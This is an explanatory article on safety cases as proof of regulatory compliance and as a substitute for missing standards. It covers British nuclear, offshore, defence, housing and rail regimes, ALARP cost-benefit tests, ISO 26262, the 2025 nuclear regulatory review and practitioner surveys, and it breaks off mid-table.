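# Safety cases as proof of compliance and as a substitute for missing standards

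## What a safety case is and how regulators use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system may be a warship, an oil platform, a railway or hospital software. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and in several industries a regulator examines it before the system may operate. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of document about any quality, such as security or reliability.

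Companies write safety cases mostly to show regulators that they have met laws and standards. Sometimes they write one because the product has no published standard yet. The practice has a long history in British industry, where much of its vocabulary comes from.

### The definition and its parts

A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Together the argument and the evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe for a given ...". The UK Ministry of Defence wrote this definition, and most later ones copy or vary it. It appears in the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 and in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the online guidance for teams that buy military equipment.

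The closing words limit the claim to a particular use and setting. A team can try to show that a helicopter is safe for carrying passengers by day over land, but nobody can show that it is safe in general. If the air force later wants to fly it at night from a ship, the old case does not cover the new use. "Safe" here means that some risk may remain, provided it is tolerable and the owner has reduced it as far as the law expects.

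The rest of the definition describes three things that have to fit together. The claim is the statement to be shown. The evidence is the tests, analyses and records that support it. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is the part that writers most often leave out. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written for people who must produce cases for British military aircraft, takes this point from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. An argument is unfounded without evidence, and even a large body of evidence needs an argument to explain it. The manual compares the writer to a defence lawyer, who cannot just hand the jury a box of documents. Unlike a defence lawyer in a criminal trial, though, the writer bears the burden of proof, because nobody presumes that the system is safe.

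The manual's own example concerns aircrew. In slightly simplified form, it runs like this:

- Claim: the aircrew are competent to do the task.
- Argument: competence takes a qualification, recent practice and regular testing, and these aircrew have all of them.
  - Sub-claim: the aircrew hold the right qualification.
    - Argument: they passed an approved course under competent instructors.
    - Evidence: the formal endorsement of the course, the instructors' certificates, the aircrew's course reports and logbooks.
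  - Sub-claim: the aircrew are in recent practice.
    - Argument: before every flight, the squadron checks each person's flying record against a fixed minimum, and it has enough flying hours and working aircraft to keep people above that minimum.
    - Evidence: the orders that set the minimum, the yearly allocation of hours, aircraft serviceability records, proof that supervisors check logbooks every month.
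  - Sub-claim: assessors test the aircrew's competence at intervals.
    - Argument: standing orders require the tests, and the tests take place.
    - Evidence: the orders, and records of the tests.

The evidence has to include activities, such as the monthly logbook check, as well as documents, because a logbook that nobody checks may be out of date, and then it can't support the claim. The whole tree is one branch of a bigger one, whose top claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. That claim typically splits into "safe to operate", which is about the machine, and "operated safely", which is about orders, supervision, crews, airfields and airspace.

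Many writers draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s. A GSN diagram shows claims as goals and breaks each goal into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. Separate symbols mark the strategy behind each split, the context in which a goal holds, and the assumptions and justifications the reasoning depends on. Claim trees are a simpler, related method. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* says both methods expose reasoning that prose tends to hide, but warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. Reviewers can also check what a diagram includes more easily than they can notice what it omits.

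The same guidance ranks arguments by strength, with a formal proof or a repeatable measurement first, then a statistical estimate, then an independent review, and last, indirect support such as "we followed a good process" or "our staff are competent". Not all reviewers in other fields use this ranking, but reviewers in nearly every field distinguish evidence about the product from evidence about the process.

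### Who writes it, who reviews it and what a regulator can do

In British defence, the contractor often writes and maintains the safety case, but the project member formally responsible for safety still owns it. ASEMS guidance is that contractors should not write the case alone, because much of what matters depends on how people will use the equipment. The Military Aviation Authority says that a case written by one expert in diagram software will never be as robust as one written by a team that includes the operators and maintainers. A safety case can range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence.

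The full safety case for a complex system is too large for anyone to sign, so people sign a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at a particular date. The project's safety committee, with an independent safety auditor if the project has appointed one, reviews the report and agrees that it describes the situation fairly. The person with delegated responsibility then authorises the report, and in doing so accepts the risk. Projects produce new reports at milestones such as the start of trials, the commitment to production and entry into service.

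The ministry considers it valid for a report to conclude that the system is not safe enough. The duty holder, the person in the chain of command who answers for the risk, then decides whether to use the system anyway. A project may also go ahead with restrictions on use while evidence is missing, provided the project team has worked out how to enforce the restrictions and whether they create new hazards.

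*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and found that independent assessors typically also examine and challenge the argument and the evidence. National regulators can accept a case, send it back for more work, issue warnings, or withhold or withdraw permission to operate. In defence, where the ministry both creates the risk and regulates it, a separate body, the Defence Safety Authority, does the regulating. Its sanctions range from a report that requires corrective action to removal of the approvals that the equipment needs to operate.

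Approval does not transfer responsibility from the project to the regulator, as ASEMS states explicitly. Safety cases are usually confidential, as Sujan and colleagues note, so outsiders can rarely check how good the average one is.

A reviewer needs an acceptance criterion, which is a test for deciding that the case is good enough. A reviewer also needs what safety engineers call defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The ministry expects projects to keep trying to refute their own case after approval, throughout the system's life. If new evidence undermines an argument that reviewers had accepted, the project has to question the whole case and may have to take the system out of service.

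### Prescriptive rules, goal-based rules and standards

Prescriptive regulation specifies the technical measures a company must take, while goal-based regulation sets a safety goal and requires the company to show how it has met it. For example, a prescriptive rule might set the height of a guard rail. A goal-based rule would instead require the company to protect people from falls and justify its choice of protection.

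Until 1974 British workplace safety law was mostly prescriptive. Each industry had its own regulations, and lawmakers added to them after accidents. The Military Aviation Authority describes trying to keep those rules up to date with new technology as impractical. A committee under Lord Robens reviewed the system from 1970, and its work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set general duties instead of detailed solutions. The Act did not require safety cases, but they spread because companies that have to show they have met a broad goal need a way to do so.

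Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that prescriptive rules encourage bureaucratic safety management, in which a company satisfies the requirements without understanding its risks, and can hold back industries that change quickly. Goal-based rules give companies more freedom but also more work. Sujan and colleagues found that the change to goal-based rules confused some industries, which needed detailed guidance from the regulator, and that regulators needed training to assess cases properly.

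Real regulatory regimes mix absolute requirements with duties to reduce risk. British law contains both, so a safety case normally has to show that the company has met the absolute requirements and dealt with whatever risk remains.

A standard is a published, agreed set of requirements for a product or process. Unlike a law, it is binding only when a law or contract refers to it. The Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4*, an earlier issue of the standard that defines a safety case, is an example of a standard made binding through contracts. The ministry devised it solely for itself and its contractors, and disclaimed liability for any other use.

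Standards can also gain legal weight less directly. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recognises some of them as "good practice", meaning that a company satisfies the law by applying them properly to the right situation. A company may use other measures if it demonstrates that they control the risk at least as well (HSE, *ALARP "at a glance"*), and that demonstration is a small safety case.

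### How much safety is enough: ALARP

Most British safety cases have to show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The 1974 Act uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

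HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant could suffer an explosion that would kill 20 people. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. A measure that removed the risk altogether would therefore avert, on average,

20 deaths × 1/100,000 per year × 25 years = 0.005 deaths.

HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so the averted deaths are worth £6,684. The explosion would also injure 340 people, 40 of them permanently, and preventing those injuries adds about £2,600. The total benefit is £9,283.

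The next step is to decide how far the cost may exceed that benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on this, and HSE has no formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: costs up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public. For the chemical plant, HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

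Suppose the measure costs £50,000. That is 5.4 times the benefit, so with a threshold of 10 the company should pay. At £200,000 the ratio is 21.5, which would seem to let the company refuse if the estimates were accurate. But estimates of rare accidents are rough. If the explosion is three times as likely as the analysts thought, the benefit triples, the ratio falls to about 7, and the measure is required. HSE warns about this problem. Where the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio that exceeds the threshold by less than a factor of three is not a compelling reason to refuse.

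The 2003 value of a prevented death is out of date. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance for Office of Rail and Road inspectors, explains that the Department for Transport produces the official figure and that RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, publishes an uprated one every year. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* record a further revision during 2025–26. Each £1 million in the value of a prevented death adds £5,000 to the benefit of the measure and, at a factor of 10, £50,000 to what the company may have to spend. At an illustrative £2 million per death, the prevented deaths alone would justify spending £100,000.

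HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own as an ALARP case. A company cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. According to ORR, whether the company can afford a measure is irrelevant. Most decisions involve no cost-benefit analysis, only a comparison with good practice. An ORR review, which the regulator followed up in March 2026, found that railway businesses could be more consistent in how they weigh costs against safety.

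When a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects companies to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then reason from first principles. This means asking what more they could do, and doing it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

### Three relations between a safety case and the rules

People who say that safety cases are "for compliance" can mean quite different things, and evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

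Where the law requires a safety case, an operator that does not produce one commits an offence or is refused permission. British offshore oil installations have needed one since the regulations that followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The duty is to produce the document, and the rules may let the operator decide most of what goes in it.

*The case shows that a standard was followed.* Here the specification already exists, and the case collects proof that the product or process meets it. ASEMS requires a defence safety case to include, at a minimum, evidence of compliance with all applicable legislation, regulations, standards and ministry policy.

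*The safety case substitutes for a missing standard.* A product may cause harm, but no standard or detailed rule yet specifies how safe it must be or how to show that it is safe enough. The developer then has to propose the safety goal and argue that the product meets it.

A single safety case can serve all of these purposes. An offshore operator might submit one because the law requires it, cite standards for the pressure vessels, and argue from first principles that a new kind of robot for inspecting them is safe. For the pressure vessels, the reviewer checks whether the evidence meets the acceptance criterion in the standard. For the robot, the operator has supplied the criterion, so the reviewer must also judge whether it is strict enough.

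### The benefits usually claimed

Advocates of safety cases make much the same claims whichever relation they have in mind.

- Clearer thinking about risk: The Health Foundation, a British charity that studied safety cases for use in hospitals, expects them to promote structured thinking and to make implicit assumptions explicit.
- Communication: a written argument gives designers, operators, managers and regulators a common account of why the system is safe, and lets the people who run it see where their own work supports that account.
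- Flexibility for new technology: companies can argue from their own circumstances and adopt new designs without waiting for a regulator to rewrite detailed rules.
- A living record of risk: a case that its owner keeps up to date preserves the reasons for past safety decisions when staff leave, and shows which parts of the argument a change to the system would affect.

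## Where laws and standards require a safety case

In Britain, the operators of nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas installations, large chemical sites and tall blocks of flats must by law produce a safety case or something close to one. Defence contractors have a similar duty by contract, and carmakers work to an international standard that requires a safety case. Airliner manufacturers do not use safety cases. British train operators needed safety cases until 2006, when a safety certificate replaced them.

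### How regulators' mandates spread safety cases

The review by Sujan and colleagues compares the rules in six industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. In early 2011, experts in each industry wrote a rapid literature review using a shared template covering the regulatory context, the reasons for introducing safety cases, the types of case in use and the lessons learned. Two other experts checked each review, and in March the team discussed the findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare.

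These were narrative reviews, so the experts chose what to read rather than searching the literature systematically. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss information and introduce bias. They also looked only at areas where safety cases already played an important part in certification, and two of the five authors worked at York, where researchers had developed GSN. A review like this is good evidence of what the rules said and what well-informed insiders thought of the results, but it doesn't show how common a problem is or whether the people on a site ever open their safety case. Parliament and ministers have also replaced several of the laws that Sujan and colleagues cite.

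Its main historical finding is that companies took up safety cases because regulators required them. The clearest example is defence, where in 1996 the second issue of Defence Standard 00-56 made the safety case an essential part of buying military equipment. The Ministry of Defence then added the same requirement to its internal rules for ships, land systems and aircraft, and safety cases became widespread in the sector. Carmakers had guidelines that mentioned safety cases before 2011, but their interest grew considerably once an international standard required one that year.

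Accidents, including the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, prompted several of these mandates. Reorganisation and new technology also contributed. The railways got their safety case regulations in 1994, when privatisation was splitting one national operator into many companies that had to coordinate. In the nuclear industry, technical trouble and high costs with British gas-cooled reactors led the state electricity board to consider an American design. The public inquiry into that design, set up in 1983, relied largely on the pre-construction safety case and took almost two years. The timing fits the view that mandates drove adoption, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the mandates and how much from the accidents or reorganisations behind them.

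Companies required to write a safety case may write it mainly for the regulator. Sujan and colleagues found that inexperienced companies could produce cases that were too complex, lacked focus and served mostly to show compliance. Reports for chemical sites often ran to several hundred pages, and the reviewers thought sites might struggle to keep up the effort without pressure from the regulator. They also saw a danger that sites would hire consultants to write standard reports with little involvement from the people who ran the plant.

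### What British law requires

The main British regimes differ in who receives the case and in what the regulator has to decide.

| Regime | Who writes the case | Who receives it | When | What the recipient decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites: licence conditions under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | The site licensee | The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which calls for the cases it wants | Before each stage of the plant's life, with periodic reviews | Whether the next stage may go ahead |
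| Offshore oil and gas: safety case regulations of 2015 | The installation's operator or owner | HSE and the offshore environmental regulator, acting together | Normally six months before a production platform starts operating; thorough review at least every five years | Whether to accept the case |
| Onshore major hazards: Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 | The operator of an "upper-tier" site | HSE or the nuclear regulator, with the environmental regulator | Before construction and again before operation; review at least every five years | What conclusions to draw, and whether to prohibit operation |
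| Defence equipment: Defence Standard 00-56 | The contractor, with the project team | The Ministry of Defence | At milestones in the project | Whether to accept the risk |
| Occupied high-rise housing in England: Building Safety Act 2022 | The "principal accountable person" | The Building Safety Regulator, on request | As soon as reasonably practicable once people live there | Whether to issue a building assessment certificate |

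**Nuclear sites.** Nobody may build or operate a nuclear installation without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Every licence carries 36 standard conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. Condition 14 requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements for the production and assessment of safety cases". The cases must cover every phase from design to decommissioning. The licensee must therefore run a system that produces good safety cases, and ONR can insist on approving parts of that system. The licensee has to submit only the cases that ONR asks for.

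Condition 23 requires the licensee to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR notes that conditions 19 and 20 require documents that justify new construction and design changes during construction. Condition 15 requires periodic review of safety cases. The conditions also define "modification" to include a change to a safety case as well as a change to the plant.

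The licensee must also have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations. The committee advises on whatever documents ONR specifies. The licensee must send ONR a record of each meeting within 14 days, and must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice, and why.

The requirements for an adequate safety case depend on the project's stage. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors have used since June 2026, an early design case is mostly a statement of intentions, claims and principles, while an operating plant needs fully developed arguments and evidence. Before construction starts, for example, the case should give confidence that the building's structure will perform its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. Under the guide, companies should also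 disclose where they have used artificial intelligence to draft a case or do its analysis.

**Offshore installations.** *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* require a safety case from the operator of a production platform and from the owner of any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. They define the owner as the person who controls the rig's operation. Regulations from 2015, which implemented a European directive, replaced them everywhere except in internal waters such as estuaries, but kept the same division of duties.

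Under the 2015 regulations, the case must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned measures to control them. It must also demonstrate that the operator has adequate arrangements for audit and a management system that will ensure compliance with health and safety law. An offshore safety case is therefore literally proof of compliance, but because much of that law is goal-based, the operator has to argue about risk to prove compliance. Once the case is accepted, the operator must follow the procedures it describes, and any material change to the case needs acceptance too.

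The COMAH regulations, which cover onshore major hazards, call the safety case a safety report. They apply to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine falls into the lower tier, and its operator has to write a major accident prevention policy. At 25 tonnes the site enters the upper tier and needs a safety report, in which the operator must show that it has identified the major accident hazards and taken the necessary measures against them.

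The authorities examine a safety report and send the operator their conclusions, but they do not "accept" the report as they accept an offshore safety case. The operator of a new site must have these conclusions before construction or operation begins. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit operation. This arrangement lets them avoid formally approving a document that may run to hundreds of pages, while keeping the power to close the site.

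**Defence.** The ministry imposes its own standard on contractors. It can also set aside some civilian law where it sees an overriding military need, but it must then achieve results at least as good as the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the military nuclear programme, takes its authority from ministry policy and cannot enforce its decisions the way ONR can. The government plans to merge the two regulators by the end of 2028.

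**High-rise housing.** The Building Safety Act 2022 introduced the newest of these duties after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The duty covers occupied buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall and contain at least two homes. The principal accountable person, usually the freeholder or management company responsible for the structure and exterior, must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure and take all reasonable steps to control them. The safety case report contains that assessment and briefly describes those steps.

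The Act does not require a tree of claims or a particular notation. The accountable person tells the regulator that the report exists and provides it on request, typically with an application for a building assessment certificate. The regulator can direct them to apply within 28 days. If it refuses the certificate, it can order improvements, but the refusal does not by itself force residents to leave. Refusing a nuclear or offshore permission works differently because people already live in these buildings.

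### Road vehicles: why the cases describe process

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011 with a second edition in 2018. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, so the standard does not cover a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun.

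Engineers first list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone. They score each hazardous event for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the driving situation occurs) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. This is the car industry's version of the safety integrity level, a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be and which development measures it needs. For example, a steering motor turning the wheel by itself at motorway speed scores the maximum on all three scales and gets grade D, because someone could die, cars spend much of their time at such speeds, and few drivers could correct the fault in time. Lowering any one score by one step would reduce the grade to C.

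The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the steering shall not move without a command", and the grade determines how much work meeting it requires. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At grade D, the target for failures that would violate the goal is a rate below one in 100 million hours. Software does not wear out, and nobody can measure its design faults in the same way, so the grade mainly determines which design, review and test methods the team should use.

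Each step produces "work products", such as plans, analyses, test reports and review records. The team compiles these in the safety case to argue that it has achieved functional safety. The easiest way to write a safety case is to list the required work products, attach each document and conclude that the system is safe because the team followed the standard. Such a case can be complete and accurate and still leave the important questions unanswered: whether the team found all the serious hazards and graded them correctly, why these methods are enough for this particular system, and how much risk remains.

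Many safety cases took this form, according to Sujan and colleagues, drawing on work from 2013. At the most extreme, companies produced bulky documentation that did little more than comply with the letter of the standard. They also repeated information available elsewhere and expressed their arguments badly. The industry did not agree on what the document was for. Some companies treated it as a store for work products, while others wanted an argument showing how those products supported the claim that the remaining risk was acceptable.

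The second group reads the current text more accurately, since the 2018 edition defines a safety case as an argument supported by evidence from the work products. But the incentives have not changed. A reviewer can check in an afternoon that a test report exists, while judging whether the tests were the right ones requires knowledge of the system and a clear acceptance criterion. Sujan and colleagues found that such criteria were poorly defined in several industries, including the car industry.

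### Airliners and railways

Manufacturers certify airliners without a safety case. The aviation authority publishes detailed requirements for large aircraft, and the manufacturer shows by test, analysis or inspection that the design meets each one. Some requirements set safety goals. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must not result from any single fault and must be "extremely improbable", which the authorities interpret as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers therefore do extensive safety analysis and submit a great deal of evidence, but they don't have to write an overall argument for what counts as safe enough, because the authority has already decided that.

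When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing requirements do not cover, the authority can write "special conditions" for it, and the manufacturer shows compliance with those. The regulator fills the gap in the rules itself, which takes expertise and staff that not every regulator has.

Aviation uses safety cases on the ground, in air traffic management. The reviewers for Sujan and colleagues found that guidance from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, described the safety case as a means of obtaining regulatory approval. Service providers and regulators also discussed safety through other channels, which often had little connection with the case. The reviewers thought the case could therefore become a document produced only for compliance.

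British railways have stopped using safety cases for train operators and the companies that manage the track. Under the 1994 regulations, each train operator wrote a safety case, which the infrastructure company reviewed and approved. Sujan and colleagues count this arrangement as a strength because it made the newly separate companies examine how their risks affected one another. They note that critics might respond that such cooperation would not have needed enforcing if privatisation had not broken up the industry.

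The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 ended the requirement for a safety case. A mainline train operator now needs a safety certificate from the Office of Rail and Road, and an infrastructure manager needs a safety authorisation. Both last up to five years. To get one, the company describes its safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding, controlling and monitoring risks, and shows that the system meets the criteria in the regulations. The main reason for the change was a 2004 European directive that introduced common certificates so that train operators would not face different national rules at each border. Britain kept the arrangement after leaving the European Union.

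The change is therefore weak evidence of whether safety cases had worked on the railways. It also kept the reasoning that goes into them. Train operators still have to assess their risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. A company that plans a significant technical or operational change must show that it has controlled the hazards by following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. Suppliers of electronic signalling still write safety cases for their equipment because the European standard requires them.

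### The 2025 review of nuclear regulation

The nuclear industry has used safety cases for longer than any other industry in Britain. In 2025 the Prime Minister asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a taskforce on civil and defence nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that safety cases had grown too large. The fifth of its 47 recommendations was to "reset" them by making them shorter and returning them to their original purpose of helping the operator run the plant.

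The review describes safety cases that have become so long and technical that the people who should use them can't "see the wood for the trees". It attributes this to how companies and the regulator respond to each other. Companies want the regulator to accept their case the first time, so they add more analysis than the law requires. They rarely challenge an inspector's demands, because they fear delay and damage to their reputation, and much of the industry faces little competitive pressure to keep costs down. Both sides then hire consultants to cope with the complexity, who have little reason to reduce it. In the defence programme, internal reviewers recheck technical data that Rolls-Royce, the technical authority, has already checked.

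Official guidance adds to the problem. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides beneath them exist to help inspectors judge a safety case, but companies often use them as instructions for what to put in one. A goal-based regime can thus become prescriptive without any change in the law. Sometimes companies only guess at what the regulator wants. Fingleton describes an operator that rejected modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, although the regulator said nobody had asked. The method could have saved substantial time and money.

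The review's evidence on length and cost is weaker than its diagnosis. It says that approvals often produce "documentation in the tens of thousands of pages", but this includes environmental assessments and planning applications as well as safety cases. It also says that safety cases and related documents consume "huge resources". It puts the cost of a delay at the Winfrith site at about £8.5 million, but that delay arose from a dispute over an asbestos licence. The taskforce did not reference its consultation responses or the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Outsiders therefore cannot check how typical the examples are, and those consulted included companies that would save money if safety cases became simpler.

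A more precise complaint concerns the numbers against which inspectors assess a case. HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, at 5% per sievert. Dividing one by the other gives

0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts per year, or 0.02 millisieverts.

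ONR uses this figure as its objective for the yearly dose to anyone outside a site in normal operation. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times as much, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert. Fingleton concludes that the objective is far too cautious. The objective does not replace the ALARP test, so a company may be allowed a higher dose or required to achieve a lower one. The comparison with natural radiation gives Fingleton's conclusion only limited support, because people cannot avoid most of that dose and the objective applies to what a company adds. The stronger objection is that the calculation applies the model at very low doses, where its estimates are most uncertain.

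The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) accepts the criticism of safety cases. It calls them "excessively detailed" and says they function as tools of regulatory compliance. It says that in future they should be concise statements of safety requirements that the operator understands and owns, "not developed by consultancies to tick boxes for regulators". The government kept the no-threshold model and the legal dose limits, but asked an expert panel to examine how the industry applies the idea of tolerable risk. It also promised to define gross disproportion in legislation.

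It is debatable how far safety cases have drifted from an original purpose. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster said that a safety case should first assure the operator, with compliance second. But British nuclear safety cases came in with the licensing law itself, so the regulator has been one of their readers from the start. On the wider reforms, *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex, raises the concern that if ministers treat caution as inefficiency, they may in effect change the level of risk that regulators regard as proportionate, even though the government says that standards will stay the same.

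Senior executives of the site operators promised at a meeting with ONR in March to simplify their safety cases, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). In June ONR replaced two older guides with a single new one for inspectors. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is for operators to use their cases in daily work, rather than produce them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. In September ONR reported to the Chancellor on these and other reforms, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

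Progress on the taskforce's 47 recommendations as a whole has been slower. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10. Some promised clarifications, including those on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles between July and September, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The government wants the new methods fully in use by summer 2027. The reset changes how licensees write safety cases, but conditions 14, 15 and 23 will still require them.

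## What practitioners say they use safety cases for

People who write and review safety cases most often say they do so to comply with a standard, a regulation or a contract. Many also find that a case helps them explain a system's safety to colleagues, customers and regulators. Few say they wrote one because no standard existed. These answers come from a few interview studies and surveys, most with fewer than 40 participants.

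### Compliance as the reason for writing a case

For *The many faces of safety cases* (2023), Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and organisations, 13 of which were Norwegian or Swedish. They held one group interview per company by video. Most of the experts wrote safety cases or assessed other people's, and about half had held more than one role.

Ten of the 17 companies gave a reason for writing a safety case, and all ten said it was to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. (Stålhane and Myklebust give this as 56%, but ten out of 17 is 59%.) The other seven gave no reason. Stålhane and Myklebust add that a safety case is often a way to protect the developer from blame, which means its writer has to defend the supplier as a lawyer would.

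For some companies, showing compliance and showing safety were the same task. Six said they built confidence in a product by showing that they had followed all the applicable rules. One company said a safety case proves nothing, because it only describes how the company worked. Sujan and colleagues found the same weakness in many of the car industry's safety cases.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. Sixteen had prepared cases that were mainly about safety. They came from several industries, with cars the most common, and 13 of them were in North America. Two analysts labelled each passage of the transcripts separately, then met to discuss their differences, and counted a motive only where both agreed that the person had expressed it. Most people had more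 than one:

- complying with a standard, regulation or contract: 12 people
- recording the argument in a structured way: 12
- keeping a "live" model of the system's safety that changes with the system: 6
- checking whether there is enough evidence: 4
- getting an overall view across different parts of a system or organisation: 4
- making up for a lack of guidance on novel or complex systems: 3
- managing risk: 3
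- finding gaps in the argument, coping with complexity, or deciding whether to deploy the system: at most 2 each

The interview questions that Diemert and colleagues published include none about motives, so these numbers probably count what people happened to mention. A direct question might have produced higher figures for every motive. Even so, it is odd that at most two people mentioned deciding whether to deploy the system, since regulators and duty holders use safety cases to make that decision. The interviewees' jobs may partly explain this. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only five had approved one.

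A company may also write its first safety case to comply with a standard and later value it for other reasons. One interviewee's team started purely because a standard required a case, but the interviewee later came to see the work as "much more important than that".

The highest figure for compliance comes from an online questionnaire with 31 respondents, which Almendra and colleagues published in 2022. Diemert and colleagues report that at least 84% of the respondents cited requirements or recommendations from regulators or from their own organisation. This figure doesn't directly measure motives, because the questionnaire asked whether writing a case was mandatory, recommended or optional, and on whose authority, but not why people wrote one. The 84% therefore includes both engineers whose company only recommends safety cases and engineers who need one by law.

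In 2012, Nair and colleagues ran an earlier, larger survey of 52 practitioners about how they managed safety evidence. According to Diemert and colleagues, respondents thought it important to use arguments to connect their evidence to the requirements of standards, and found it hard to judge how well a piece of evidence supported a claim or a standard's objective. Collecting every document a standard requires does not necessarily remove that difficulty.

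### Before and after the car industry's standard

If standards are the main reason people write safety cases, engineers with no standard requiring them should give other reasons. Törner and Öhman (2008) provide a rough test in *Automotive Safety Case*. They interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish vehicle manufacturers three years before the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, began to require safety cases.

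The engineers gave 18 reasons for introducing safety cases and 21 ways to use them. They hoped a case would support design work, organise technical information, help people communicate and help define how much risk was acceptable. Diemert and colleagues compared these answers with their own findings and suggested that motives may have shifted since 2008 because more standards now require a case.

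The comparison fits that explanation but cannot establish it. The Swedish engineers were discussing something their companies might adopt, so they naturally talked about what it could do for them. The 2024 interviewees were describing work they had already done, mostly on another continent and often in other industries. Interviewing the same companies before and after 2011 would have been a much better test, but nobody did. The later interviewees still valued safety cases for two of the older reasons, documenting arguments and communication, so the standard seems to have given carmakers another reason to write a case without removing the ones they already had.

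In their 2008 answers, the engineers said they wanted the safety case to help define acceptable risk, which no standard for their industry had yet done. This is close to using a safety case in place of a standard. ISO 26262 later met part of that need by giving carmakers a common way to grade hazards.

### Communication and clearer thinking

Thirteen of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed said that safety cases improved communication, either inside the company or with customers, suppliers, assessors and authorities. Inside a company, software developers can use the safety case to learn why they have to do something in a particular way. For example, a developer who sees two sensors measuring the same thing might remove one to save money. The safety case would show that a claim depends on the second sensor working when the first one fails.

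Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, looked at benefits in more detail with a smaller group. They interviewed nine people: two software developers, two safety analysts, an industrial researcher, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. They sorted the benefits that came up into four themes and asked the interviewees to rate each theme from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

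| Benefit | Interviewees who raised it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Providing a framework for thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Filling the gap for new systems that have no regulations or guidelines | 2 | 3.71 |
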